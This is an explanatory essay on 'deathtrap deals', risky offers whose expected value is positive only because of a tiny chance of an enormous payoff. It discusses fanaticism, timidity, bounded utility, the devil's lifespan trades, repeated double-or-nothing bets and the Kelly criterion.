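# Deathtrap deals: when expected value favours an offer that will almost certainly do harm

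## What a deathtrap deal is

A deathtrap deal is an offer that will almost certainly leave the person who accepts it worse off, can't be undone once accepted, and looks good on average only because of a very unlikely, very large payoff. This average is the offer's expected value, in which each possible result is weighted by its probability. The standard advice in decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, is to take the option with the highest expected value. Norton notes in *Paradoxes For Probability* that such averages are a good guide for many ordinary decisions. They become contentious when almost the whole average comes from a result that almost never happens, as it does in a deathtrap deal.

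"Deathtrap deal" is a label rather than an established term. Philosophers usually discuss fanaticism, the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than some arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough good. Wilkinson uses this word in *In defence of fanaticism*, while others call nearly the same view recklessness. Philosophers also discuss Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Fanaticism is a claim about how to rank options, and a deathtrap deal is an option that a fanatic would have to take. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) has the nearest wording to the label, in a warning that people who follow the standard advice will in some situations "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door".

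### One raffle ticket

Take a raffle ticket that costs 1 and carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 2,000. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and this one has two entries: a net gain of 1,999 with probability 0.001, and a net loss of 1 with probability 0.999. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

0.001 × 1,999 + 0.999 × (−1) = 1.999 − 0.999 = +1

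The idea goes back to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged in 1654 about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. As Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*, Pascal proposed giving each player the expected value of his position. The proposal generalises to the rule that one should prefer whichever of two gambles has the higher expected value.

By that rule, the ticket is worth twice its price. The mean result is a gain of 1, but no buyer gets that result. One in a thousand ends up 1,999 richer, and the rest end up 1 poorer. The median, which is the outcome at the midpoint of the probability when outcomes are ranked from worst to best, is −1. The gap between mean and median can grow without limit. Raising the prize to 2 million increases the mean to +1,999, but the median stays at −1 and 99.9% of buyers still lose.

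The 1 in 1,000 might be the chance of drawing a particular numbered ball from a drum. Often, though, the taker (the person who decides whether to accept) has only a credence, which is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* allows both readings, and the arithmetic is the same for either.

Money is a poor measure of what people care about, which was an early objection to Pascal's rule. Buchak points out that nobody should risk their last dollar for an even chance of getting two if losing it means going hungry. Daniel Bernoulli (in 1738) and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings instead of the money itself. Expected utility is this revised average, with outcomes measured by how much the taker cares about them. The measure need not be selfish, since a taker may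 care most about other people's lives.

Bernoulli took utility to be the logarithm of a person's total wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. On that scale, somebody who owns 100 should refuse the raffle ticket and somebody who owns 10,000 should buy it. The answer changes at a wealth of roughly 800. If the prize rises to about 2.3 million, still with a 1-in-1,000 chance, the person with 100 should buy the ticket too. The logarithm grows slowly but has no ceiling, so it is an example of unbounded utility, where for any outcome there is another twice as good. If the taker's scale is unbounded, the offerer (whoever sets the terms of the deal) can always make up for a smaller probability by naming a larger prize. If the scale has a ceiling, some probabilities are too small for any prize to make up for.

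### Deleting the rarest outcomes

We can measure how much a deal's expected value depends on its rarest outcomes by removing them and recalculating. Without its one-in-a-thousand winning outcome, the raffle ticket's expected value falls from +1 to −1, so the case for buying it depends entirely on that outcome.

The test needs a rule for what to delete. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, work inward from the best and worst payoffs, using a small threshold, say 1 in 100. A payoff lies in the right tail of the prospect if the chance of getting that payoff or a better one is below the threshold, and in the left tail if the chance of getting that payoff or a worse one is. This rule doesn't depend on how finely one describes the outcomes, whereas a rule that deleted each improbable outcome separately would. "Ten more years of happy life" may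 have a probability of one half, while each exact way those years could go has a probability close to zero.

The result can depend on which threshold one chooses. The raffle prize is in the tail if the threshold is 1 in 100, but not if it is 1 in 10,000. It is therefore more informative to report how much probability one has to delete before the sum changes sign, which is 1 in 1,000 for the raffle ticket.

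Cold Takes' *Expected Value* describes a scratch card that pays nothing with probability 80%, $1 with probability 15%, $10 with probability 4.9999%, and $100,000 with probability 0.0001%. Its expected value is about $0.75 (the essay gives $0.85, an addition error). If the card costs 50 cents, the median result is a loss, as with the raffle ticket, because four buyers in five win nothing. Unlike the raffle ticket, however, the card would still be worth about 65 cents without its one-in-a-million jackpot, so the case for buying it does not depend on an extremely unlikely win.

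Some philosophers want to turn deletion into a rule for choosing. Monton would treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, and Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* describes a "truncated" version of expected value that drops very improbable outcomes and maximises over the rest. Beckstead and Thomas formulate a more careful variant that ignores the tails except to break ties, and argue that even this leads to implausible choices. Using deletion to diagnose a deal doesn't commit anyone to these rules, because a taker can find that expected value favours the deal only because of its tail and still accept it.

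### Four marks, and three deals that lack one

A deathtrap deal has four features. Its expected value, or expected utility, is positive by the taker's own estimates. It will very probably harm the taker, meaning that the likely result is worse, by the taker's own measure, than refusing. Its positive expected value depends on a small chance of a very large payoff. Finally, the harm is irreversible, so the taker can neither recover what is lost nor make up for it with later choices. The raffle ticket lacks only irreversibility, since most people can spare the 1 it costs. If the taker had to stake their livelihood or the rest of their life on the ticket, for a proportionally larger prize, it would have all four features.

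Ordinary prudence can look similar to taking a deathtrap deal. Cold Takes gives the example of health insurance that costs $5,000 a year and covers a well-under-1% chance of needing a $100,000 payout. In money this is a bad deal, with an expected loss of more than $4,000. It can still have positive expected utility, because money is worth far more to someone who needs an expensive treatment. The policyholder will probably end the year $5,000 down, and the case for the policy depends entirely on the rare illness. Insurance can therefore have three of the marks of a deathtrap deal, but it lacks irreversible harm. The household has planned for the premium and can stop paying it next year, and the policy protects against a loss that might well be irreversible.

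A vaccine against a rare disease is a harder case. Suppose the disease kills 1 unvaccinated person in 100,000, and the vaccine prevents it completely but causes a sore arm. Nearly everyone who has the injection is slightly worse off for it, and the chance that it saves any one person's life is tiny. The vaccine still lacks one of the four marks of a deathtrap deal, irreversible harm, because a sore arm heals in a day or two even though the injection can't be undone. If the injection left most people permanently disabled, and the expected value was positive only because the life it might save was given an astronomically high value, it would be a deathtrap deal. Whether the benefit counts as a tail event also depends on whose point of view we take. For one patient it is a 1-in-100,000 event, but a health service that vaccinates ten million people can count on preventing about a hundred deaths.

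Whether a start-up investment is a deathtrap deal depends largely on the numbers. Suppose nine start-ups in ten return nothing and the tenth returns twenty times the stake. The mean result is a doubling and the median is a total loss, but a 10% chance is too high to count as a tail outcome at any reasonable threshold. Someone who invests equal sums in thirty such companies, whose results are independent, has about a 4% chance of losing everything and about an 82% chance of making a profit. Someone who mortgages their house to invest in just one is closer to a deathtrap deal, because the probable loss may take decades to repair. If the chance of success also falls to 1 in 10,000, and the payoff rises enough to compensate, the deal has all four marks.

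A long shot is not a trap merely because it will probably fail. Research, rescue attempts and job applications often fail, and a person who refused everything that would probably fail would do very little. Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2: Why it can be OK to predictably lose* defends such choices. Whether a long shot is a trap depends on how much harm failure would do and whether the taker could still try something else.

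### Why maximise expected value at all

The most familiar reason is the law of large numbers. When someone repeats the same gamble many times and the results are independent, the average gain per play will very probably be close to the expected value. A person who buys 100 of the raffle tickets, each for a separate draw, has a 9.5% chance of being ahead at the end. With 1,000 tickets the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is about 93%. The gambles don't have to be identical. Cold Takes suggests thinking of a lifetime's financial decisions as a pile of lottery tickets with different odds. If the pile is big enough, the total gain will be close to the sum of the tickets' expected values.

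This reasoning is much weaker in the cases that matter here. People choose a career or a spouse a handful of times at most, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and it is unclear why averages over imaginary repetitions should govern a single choice. Real gambles are also often not independent, and the law of large numbers provides only a high probability. The problem is worse when a choice can end all later choices, because the average is only relevant if the player can keep playing. For example, someone who spends everything they own on their first raffle ticket has a 99.9% chance of never buying a second.

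The other main support comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It starts from conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a preference between two lotteries survives when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third.
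- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a person's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility scale on which that person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof does not assume that choices are repeated, so the argument applies equally to one-off and daily choices. It also covers ruin, which is one more outcome on the scale.

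However, the theorem shows only that some utility scale fits the person's preferences. It doesn't establish whether that scale rises in proportion to money or years of life, or whether it has a ceiling. Buchak distinguishes two readings of "maximise expected utility": maximising the expectation of the utility function you already have, and having preferences that some utility function fits. The axioms are equivalent only to the second. So a person who turns down a deathtrap deal need not have broken any of them, because the prize may not be worth the risk on that person's scale. The argument for accepting applies to someone who already believes, on other grounds, that twice as many years or lives are twice as good, however large the numbers get, and who treats that measure as the utility to maximise. Many people believe this about lives.

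Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, agrees that the usual arguments fail to favour expected value over more cautious rules in moral decisions. Zhao argues instead that each decision belongs to a larger series, and that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer the whole series to follow expected value. This may well be the best case for taking ordinary long shots, but it is weakest when the first decision could prevent any later ones.

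### Honest terms and dishonest ones

So far the raffle has been honest. The drum is fair and the prize exists, so the taker only has to decide whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of 2,000 is worth the stake. Even an honest deathtrap deal can be bad, if it is a mistake to risk so much on so small a chance. Whether it is a mistake depends on how risky prospects should be valued.

A taker known to accept every offer with a positive expected value can also be exploited by a swindler who has no prize to give. The taker only needs some credence, however slight, that the swindler will keep his promise. At a credence of one in a million, a promise of 2 million in exchange for 1 has an expected value of +1, the same as the honest ticket. If a warier taker halves the credence, the swindler can simply double the promise, since he won't keep it anyway. The trick fails if the taker's credence drops at least as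 fast as the promise grows. Even without a swindler, small probabilities are easy to get wrong. A reader commenting on the forum page of Carlsmith's essay would, in a real emergency, favour saving one person almost for certain over a 1% chance of saving a thousand, partly because they would doubt that the chance is really 1%.

The two worries need different remedies. Someone might think the honest ticket is well worth buying and still refuse all such offers from strangers, because a reputation for accepting them attracts more. Someone who refuses for that reason has not yet found anything wrong with the arithmetic, so they will have no argument against an honest offer.

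## The devil's offer of a longer life at slightly higher risk

The raffle ticket was a single offer that the buyer could judge as a whole, but a deathtrap deal can also come as a long series of small trades that each seem sensible. Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999, and otherwise the holder dies that night. The taker agrees. The devil next offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², then a thousand with probability 0.999³, and so on. No draw takes place along the way, because the taker is only exchanging tickets. Within an hour, the taker has made 50,000 trades.

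| Trades made | Years promised | Chance of getting them | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 9.99 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% | about 5 × 10^692 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 | about 4.5 × 10^9,995 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 | about 2 × 10^49,978 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 10 × 0.999, or 9.99, so expected value favours every trade. But someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night.

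The first trade is not a deathtrap deal, since it turns out well 999 times in 1,000, but swapping the first ticket directly for the last would be. That swap exchanges a certain year of life for almost certain death, nobody can reverse it, and its whole expected value comes from a chance of survival of about 2 in 10^22. No single trade turns a safe ticket into a dangerous one, because the chance of survival takes 693 trades to halve. The taker also trades away some excellent tickets on the way. As Petra Kosonen points out in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, someone who stopped after ten trades would have a better than 99% chance of living ten billion years.

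### Why one of three things has to give

Beckstead and Thomas turn the story into a general argument. It has three premises:

1. Whatever payoff a ticket offers, and at whatever probability, some larger payoff would more than make up for a slight fall in that probability.
2. A finite number of slight falls can bring the probability from certainty down to any level above zero.
3. "Better than" is transitive, so the last ticket in a chain of improvements is better than the first.

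Together, the premises imply fanaticism, because a chain of such offers can lead from any sure payoff to an arbitrarily small chance of a vast one.

The second premise is arithmetic. Even if the falls get smaller and smaller, so that the probability approaches 30%, say, without passing it, it eventually gets so close that one more slight fall would reach 30% and another would take it below. The remaining options are to reject the first premise, reject the third, or accept the conclusion.

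Rejecting the first premise is called timidity. Beckstead and Thomas define it to mean that, however small a difference in probability has to be to count as slight, there is some payoff and some pair of slightly different probabilities such that no finite payoff at the lower probability is better than the original payoff at the higher one. Timidity therefore doesn't depend on the devil's particular numbers. A person who thinks ten times as many years is too little for a 0.1% fall in probability can ask for a thousand times as many, or a million. They are timid only if, at some point, no finite number of years would be enough.

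Rejecting the rule that people should maximise expected value is not enough to escape the argument, because the argument does not assume it. Buchak's alternative to expected utility theory lets a cautious person give extra weight to worse outcomes, for instance by squaring the probability of the good one. If years are valued in proportion to their number, each of the devil's trades then multiplies the ticket's value by 9.98 instead of 9.99, so a person who is cautious in this way still accepts all 50,000 trades.

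### What each way out costs

The taker could reject the third premise, transitivity, and hold that every ticket is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first. The philosopher Larry Temkin has explored this kind of view at length. Such preferences are circular, which leaves the taker open to exploitation. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, this person trades A for C and C for B, then pays a small sum to trade B for A. They now have what they started with and less money, and the offerer can begin again. Rejecting transitivity also doesn't tell the dying person when to stop, since after ten trades the eleventh still looks like an improvement, and so does the twelfth. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, but they think it reasonable for readers to become more confident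 in doing so, since their paper raises new problems only for rejecting the other two premises.

A fanatic accepts the last ticket. They would also give up a certain hundred years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough life. This is hard to believe, and it also causes trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of value if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, or 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which is infinite. Every actual prize is finite, so a fanatic who has just played would swap the winnings, whatever they are, for a fresh game. Yet before playing, the two games are equally good. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatic can construct a gamble with this property, whether or not they accept expected utility theory. A fanatic must therefore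 reject at least one of two very plausible principles. The first is that a prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other. The second is that a prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

A fanatic can lose money this way. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes one who owns a gamble that always pays one unit more than an ordinary St Petersburg gamble. Once they learn the result, they will pay $100 to swap it for an ordinary St Petersburg gamble. Foreseeing this, they pay $50 beforehand to rule out the swap. They could have kept the better gamble without paying anything by refusing every offer.

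Fanatics also have difficulty with infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of a long finite life is better than a guaranteed century of life, the same tiny chance of living for ever must be better too. The size of the chance then makes no difference, as long as it is above zero. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that is almost sure, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. It can spend its resources on an extremely good society or on research into achieving infinite value. Fanatics would probably spend nearly everything on the research, and keep doing so even as each failure made success less likely.

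Timidity, the remaining way out, avoids these results but requires refusing at least one trade that looks excellent. Beckstead and Thomas make the refusal harder to defend by splitting the trade into small steps. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives, and a timid person thinks this at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. The first change makes the mechanism save 10,000 lives, except in one winning draw out of a hundred, when it fails and saves only 999. This is clearly better. The second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 lives with probability 9.9%, and nobody if it fails. Each change multiplied the likely benefit by ten and, at worst, saved one fewer life in an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The timid person has to say that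 at least one of these changes was not an improvement.

Timidity also makes a choice depend on places that the choice can't affect. Suppose a remote galaxy has some chance of containing a small population, whatever we do. Our first option is to create a trillion times as many people here if that galaxy is populated. Our second is to create only the small number here, in a different situation that is a trillion times less likely. The first option seems obviously better, if creating good lives is valuable at all. But counted across both galaxies, the first option gives a vast population with a certain probability, and the second gives a small population with a very slightly higher probability. A timid person must, in some case like this, deny that the first option is better. Wilkinson counts this kind of dependence on remote events among the reasons to accept fanaticism.

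### An argument or a sales technique

The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a more elaborate version of the devil's offer in *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), based on an argument by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Dai had pointed out that a person whose utility rises without limit as life gets longer must be willing to trade an 80% chance of a very long life for a minuscule chance of a sufficiently longer one. Yudkowsky noticed that a salesman could lead someone to this trade through a series of steps that each seem attractive.

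The customer starts with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years (1 followed by ten billion zeros) and a 20% chance of dying within an hour. For one penny, the salesman offers to replace the number of years with 10 raised to the power of that number. The chance of survival falls by one part in a million, to 79.99992%. He then repeats the offer free of charge. After about 2.3 billion repetitions, the customer has 1 chance in 10^1000 of surviving. The number of years is now a tower of exponents, ten to the power of ten to the power of ten, more than two billion levels high. For another penny, the salesman offers to restore the original 80% chance of 10^(10^10) years. The customer accepts, having now paid two pence to return to the starting position, and the salesman has a new series of offers ready.

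Yudkowsky writes this as a sales pitch. The salesman dwells on the extra years and mentions the extra risk in passing. He compares each ticket with the one before, never with the first. When the customer hesitates, he asks what refusing would imply about all the earlier purchases.

These techniques make no difference to somebody who values years in strict proportion to their number. That person would swap the first ticket for the last directly, so they gain nothing by taking it in steps and nobody has tricked them. The steps matter to a person who would refuse the direct swap but accepts each small trade, because they end up with a ticket they would have turned down at the start. This shows that their judgments conflict, but not which judgment is wrong. They could equally conclude that the last ticket is better because each trade was good, or that some trade was bad because the last ticket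 is worse. Yudkowsky admits that the case confuses him, and his salesman correctly remarks that a customer who rejects the whole path has "got to refuse some particular step along the way".

Which way to reason depends on how far we trust each judgment. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the horror of the last ticket may be unreliable because people have a poor grasp of enormous payoffs, but the same doubt applies to the later trades. Almost everyone can see why ten years are better than one, but very few have any sense of how 10^50,000 years differ from 10^49,999. One commenter on *The Lifespan Dilemma* said such differences mean about as little as the difference between a billion dollars and a billion and one. A defender of the chain can fairly answer that nobody has to imagine the numbers, because a general principle covers every step. But the principle gets most of its appeal from the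 early steps, and the taker still has to decide whether it holds for the later ones. The chain is therefore a good argument against keeping all of one's initial judgments, but a much weaker argument for taking the last ticket.

Several of Yudkowsky's readers proposed stopping at some point. One would stop when the chance of survival fell to about 79%, and another asked why the limit should be there and not slightly lower. A better answer would explain why the next trade is worse than the one before it. The encyclopedia entry *Lifespan Dilemma* on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, gives two ways to reject the final trade: give up maximising expected utility, or put a limit on utility.

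### A ceiling on the value of years

The devil can still trap a taker who values each extra year less than the one before. Suppose the taker values years by their logarithm, as Bernoulli valued wealth. After about a thousand of the devil's trades, another tenfold increase no longer makes up for the added risk, so the taker stops, with about a 37% chance of survival. The devil can then start again by offering to square the number of years, which doubles its logarithm. Yudkowsky's salesman raises the stakes in much the same way, and boasts that his offers are good even for a customer with logarithmic utility.

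With a ceiling, the taker can stop for good. Take the utility scale

utility = 1 − e^(−years/1000),

where e is about 2.718. No further life has a utility of 0, a thousand years have 0.63, and no number of years quite reaches 1.

| Trades made | Years | Chance | Utility of the years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.0952 | 0.0950 |
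| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.6321 | 0.6302 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.99995 | 0.9960 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | just under 1 | 0.9950 |

The taker accepts four trades and refuses the fifth. Ten thousand years already have a utility of 0.99995, so another 90,000 can add at most about 0.000045. The fifth trade would also cut the taker's chance of getting anything by a thousandth, which lowers expected utility by about 0.001, roughly twenty-two times the possible gain. Every later trade is worse still, because the chance keeps falling and the utility has almost no room to rise. The taker ends up with a 99.6% chance of ten thousand years.

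The drawback is that this taker, once sure of 10,000 years, will turn down any offer with a risk of death above about 1 in 22,000, even if it promises 10^50,000 happy years. Once sure of 50,000 years, they won't accept a risk above about 2 in 10^22. Beckstead and Thomas show how extreme this is with a fair coin. In both options, heads brings a very long happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. The second option extends the happy life from 10^10 years to 10^80, and the misery by one second. On the scale above, the extra happy years add less than 1 divided by a number with four million digits. If a year of misery is about as bad as the first extra year of happiness is good, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years. The taker therefore prefers the first option, even though neither outcome of the coin toss is improbable.

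A taker might accept all this if extra years eventually stop making a life better. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a classic statement of this view, and boredom is an obvious reason to hold it. Beckstead and Thomas doubt it even for years of life, and find it less believable for other goods. Saving a second million people, for example, seems to matter as much as saving the first. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept. If the scale above were mirrored for bad outcomes, someone facing a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years of misery would prefer a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, because the slightly better chance of escape would outweigh ten times as much suffering.

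The position of the ceiling matters as well. If we replace 1,000 in the formula with a million, the taker accepts seven trades instead of four. The mathematics favours neither number, so a taker who picks one merely because it stops the trades at a comfortable point has not explained why stopping there is right. A ceiling also doesn't rule out every deathtrap deal. On the original scale, one certain year has a utility of about 0.001, so the taker would give it up for a 1-in-900 chance of 10,000 years and almost certainly die that night. With the higher ceiling, they would accept about a 1-in-900,000 chance of a long enough life. *Tiny probabilities of great value* makes the same point more generally, noting that the results can still look fanatical if the cap on utility is very high.

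A ceiling on the value of the whole world, rather than of one person's life, can even create new cases in which expected value favours a long shot. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report a happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. One policy would modestly help everyone alive if the history is true, as it almost certainly is. Another would help a few people, and only if the history is false. If the history is true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing. The second policy can therefore have the higher expected value, although it will almost certainly help no one.

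A taker who finds the ceiling plausible but isn't certain of it faces a further difficulty. Many such people would give some credence to the view that twice as many good years are twice as good, without limit. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who applies expected utility theory to this doubt as they would to any other uncertainty, and who never goes against a preference shared by all the theories they take seriously. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, this person's own utility scale must be a weighted sum of the scales in those theories. If even one of those scales has no ceiling, neither does the sum, and the person has to be a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a possible objection to handling moral doubt in that way. Someone who acts only on the theory they find most credible can keep the ceiling.

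### Small probabilities as strings of larger ones

The best case for following the devil further comes from Carlsmith, who argues in *On expected utility, part 2* that a small probability is really a series of larger ones. He would rather toss a coin that saves five people on heads and nobody on tails than save one person for certain. He would also rather toss a coin that saves fifteen on heads than save five for certain. Suppose someone takes the first toss and it lands heads, but before the five are saved, they are offered a second toss for fifteen. If they accept, they have in effect chosen a 25% chance of saving fifteen people over a certainty of saving one, through two choices that each had an even chance of success.

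Carlsmith backs this up with a warning about inconsistency. A person might want to stop at five before the first toss, but want to go on once that toss has landed heads. An offerer can start them with a ticket for the double toss and charge a dollar to change it to the single toss. If the coin lands heads, the offerer can charge another dollar to change it back. Half the time, this person ends up two dollars poorer with the ticket they had at the start.

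Longer strings work the same way. If saving any number of people for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of saving twice as many, then after seven tosses, saving one person for certain is as good as a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving a thousand is a higher chance of saving more people, so it is also better than saving one person for certain. In the devil's case, each trade is like rolling a thousand-sided die with death on one face. The final ticket amounts to 50,000 rolls, each of which the taker would accept if it were the only one.

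The obvious reply is that Carlsmith's seven tosses require 128 lives to be worth twice as much as 64, which few people would dispute, whereas the devil's 50,000 rolls require 10^50,000 years to be worth enough more than 10^49,999 to justify the risk. Someone whose utility has a ceiling can consistently deny the second claim. On the scale used above, they roll four times and decline the fifth, whether they decide before the first roll or after the fourth. Carlsmith accepts this limitation. He says that with unbounded utility his argument leads straight to fanaticism, which he calls a red flag and gives as one reason for his interest in bounded utility.

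Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities, but the string of rolls causes serious trouble for it. Suppose a person ignores the tails of every prospect, with the threshold at 1 in 100. If the devil offers them tickets, they make 4,602 trades and stop with a chance of survival only just above 1%. If the devil offers them the die instead, each roll carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, which is below their threshold, so they ignore it and keep rolling until they die. Before the first roll, they would choose to stop after 4,602 rolls, but if they survived that many, they would want to roll again. Carlsmith's offerer exploits this inconsistency. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues more generally that people who discount small probabilities to zero violate the independence axiom, and that the resulting exposure to money pumps undermines the view.

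Beckstead and Thomas object to the threshold itself. This person would rather create one life with a probability just above the threshold than 10^80 lives with a probability just below it, even if the two probabilities differ by trillionths of a percent.

### Choosing the whole chain in advance

In the devil's original offer, the taker learns nothing between trades, so trading step by step offers the same prospects as choosing once from a list of all 50,001 tickets. Many takers would also end up with the same ticket either way. On the scale with a ceiling, expected utility rises up to the fourth trade and falls with every later one, so both methods lead to the ticket for 10,000 years. Someone who values years in proportion to their number would end up with the last ticket by either method.

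Choosing one trade at a time and choosing from the full list can give different results if the taker looks only one step ahead. Suppose the taker uses the scale with a ceiling but gives a billionth of the weight to the view that value keeps rising in proportion to years. The fifth trade still looks bad, because 100,000 years are too few for that view to matter, so a taker who considers only the next ticket stops at the fourth. But the tenth ticket is better than the fourth, because its ten billion years make up for the extra risk even at that tiny weight, and every further trade is an improvement. A taker choosing from the full list would therefore pick the last ticket and almost certainly die, whereas the step-by-step method would have given them a 99.6% chance of ten thousand years.

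A person who would refuse to swap the first ticket directly for the last has more to gain from seeing the whole list. They can choose the ten-billion-year ticket before the devil begins, instead of ending up with nothing after a series of reasonable trades. Choosing in advance matters even more if the devil never runs out of offers. In that case, no ticket is best for someone who puts no upper limit on the value of a longer life, and if they accept every improvement, they will keep trading forever and never use a ticket.

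*A response to Puzzles for Everyone*, a forum essay about Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma, recommends choosing a procedure for the whole series of trades. Before each trade, the taker draws a ball from an urn, accepts if it is black, and stops at the first ball of another colour. If 90% of the balls are black, the taker makes nine trades on average and has about a 99% chance of survival. The essay defends this as a sensible balance between wanting more years and disliking risk, and denies that accepting a trade has to express a view about its expected payoff.

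The urn keeps the taker away from the last ticket, but one time in ten the first ball is not black, and the taker gets a single year when ten billion were nearly certain. By the standard of expected utility, drawing among tickets at random can never be better than taking the best one. The urn doesn't remove the arbitrariness either, since someone has to decide how many balls should be black. A commenter on the essay would rather take a fixed number of tickets, but admits that it remains puzzling how to justify not taking one more.

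A taker who plans to stop after ten trades, but still thinks eleven would be better, must also refuse the eleventh against their own current judgment. This is called binding, and Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against it under the name of resolute choice. A taker with a ceiling doesn't need binding, because the fifth ticket is worse than the fourth by their own scale.

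## Staking everything on a favourable coin, again and again

Each of the devil's trades lowered the chance of survival by only a thousandth, so the danger took hundreds of trades to build up. It builds up much faster with repeated double-or-nothing bets. Suppose a taker can stake everything they have on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. They double their stake if it lands heads and lose it all if it lands tails. After each win, they can stake the whole amount again on the same terms.

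One round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 times the stake. The rounds are independent, so after n rounds the expected value is 1.02^n times the starting stake, and the chance of having anything left is 0.51^n.

| Rounds | Holdings if every toss wins | Chance of that | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the start | 51% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 4 times | 26% | 1.04 |
| 7 | 128 times | 0.9% | 1.15 |
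| 10 | 1,024 times | about 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 times | about 6 in 10^30 | 7.2 |

A plan to play seven rounds has all four marks of a deathtrap deal if the stake is something the taker can't replace. The chance of winning all seven is below 1 in 100, and the plan's whole expected value depends on that outcome. A single round is not a deathtrap deal, because it is slightly more likely to go well than badly, and a 51% chance is far too high to count as a tail.

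The odds are the same on every toss, but the taker needs every toss to land heads, because each stake includes all earlier winnings. If a million people each play ten rounds, about 1,190 of them end up with 1,024 times what they staked, and everyone else has nothing. The million people together hold 22% more than they started with.

Someone who decides one round at a time may never think about the odds of the whole series. Before the tenth toss, a surviving player has 512 times the original stake and a 51% chance of doubling it, so by expected value the tenth toss is as attractive as the first. Planning ahead doesn't help a player who maximises expected value, because a plan with one more round always has a higher expected value, as with the devil's tickets. If the offers never run out, a player who accepts them all will lose everything with probability 1. Accepting every round is therefore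 worse than refusing every round, even though each extra round raises the expected value.

### How much of one's wealth to stake

A gambler with a favourable coin doesn't normally have to stake everything. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a formula for the fraction of their wealth a gambler should bet to make it grow as fast as possible.

Suppose a bettor stakes the same fraction f of their current wealth on every toss, at even odds. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n tosses with k wins, their wealth is the starting amount multiplied by

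(1 + f)^k × (1 − f)^(n−k)

The order of wins and losses makes no difference. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the average growth per toss:

(k/n) ln(1 + f) + ((n−k)/n) ln(1 − f)

If p is the probability of winning, the law of large numbers brings k/n close to p over many tosses. The long-run growth rate is therefore

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

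To find the best fraction, we set the derivative to zero:

p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

Multiplying out gives p − pf = 1 − p + f − pf, so f = 2p − 1. For a coin with p = 0.51, the bettor should stake 2% of their wealth each time. Staking everything is the worst choice by this standard, since g(f) falls without limit as f approaches 1.

The table shows what happens to people who stake different fractions on this coin 1,000 times.

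| Fraction staked each time | Mean wealth after 1,000 tosses | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.49 times the start | 1.22 times |
| 4% | 2.22 times | 1.00 times |
| 10% | 7.4 times | 0.05 times |
| 100% | about 400 million times | 0 |

Mean final wealth rises with the fraction staked, but median final wealth peaks at a stake of 2%, the Kelly fraction. At about twice that, 4%, typical growth falls to zero. Someone who stakes 10% each time will typically lose about 95% of their wealth, even though every bet is in their favour.

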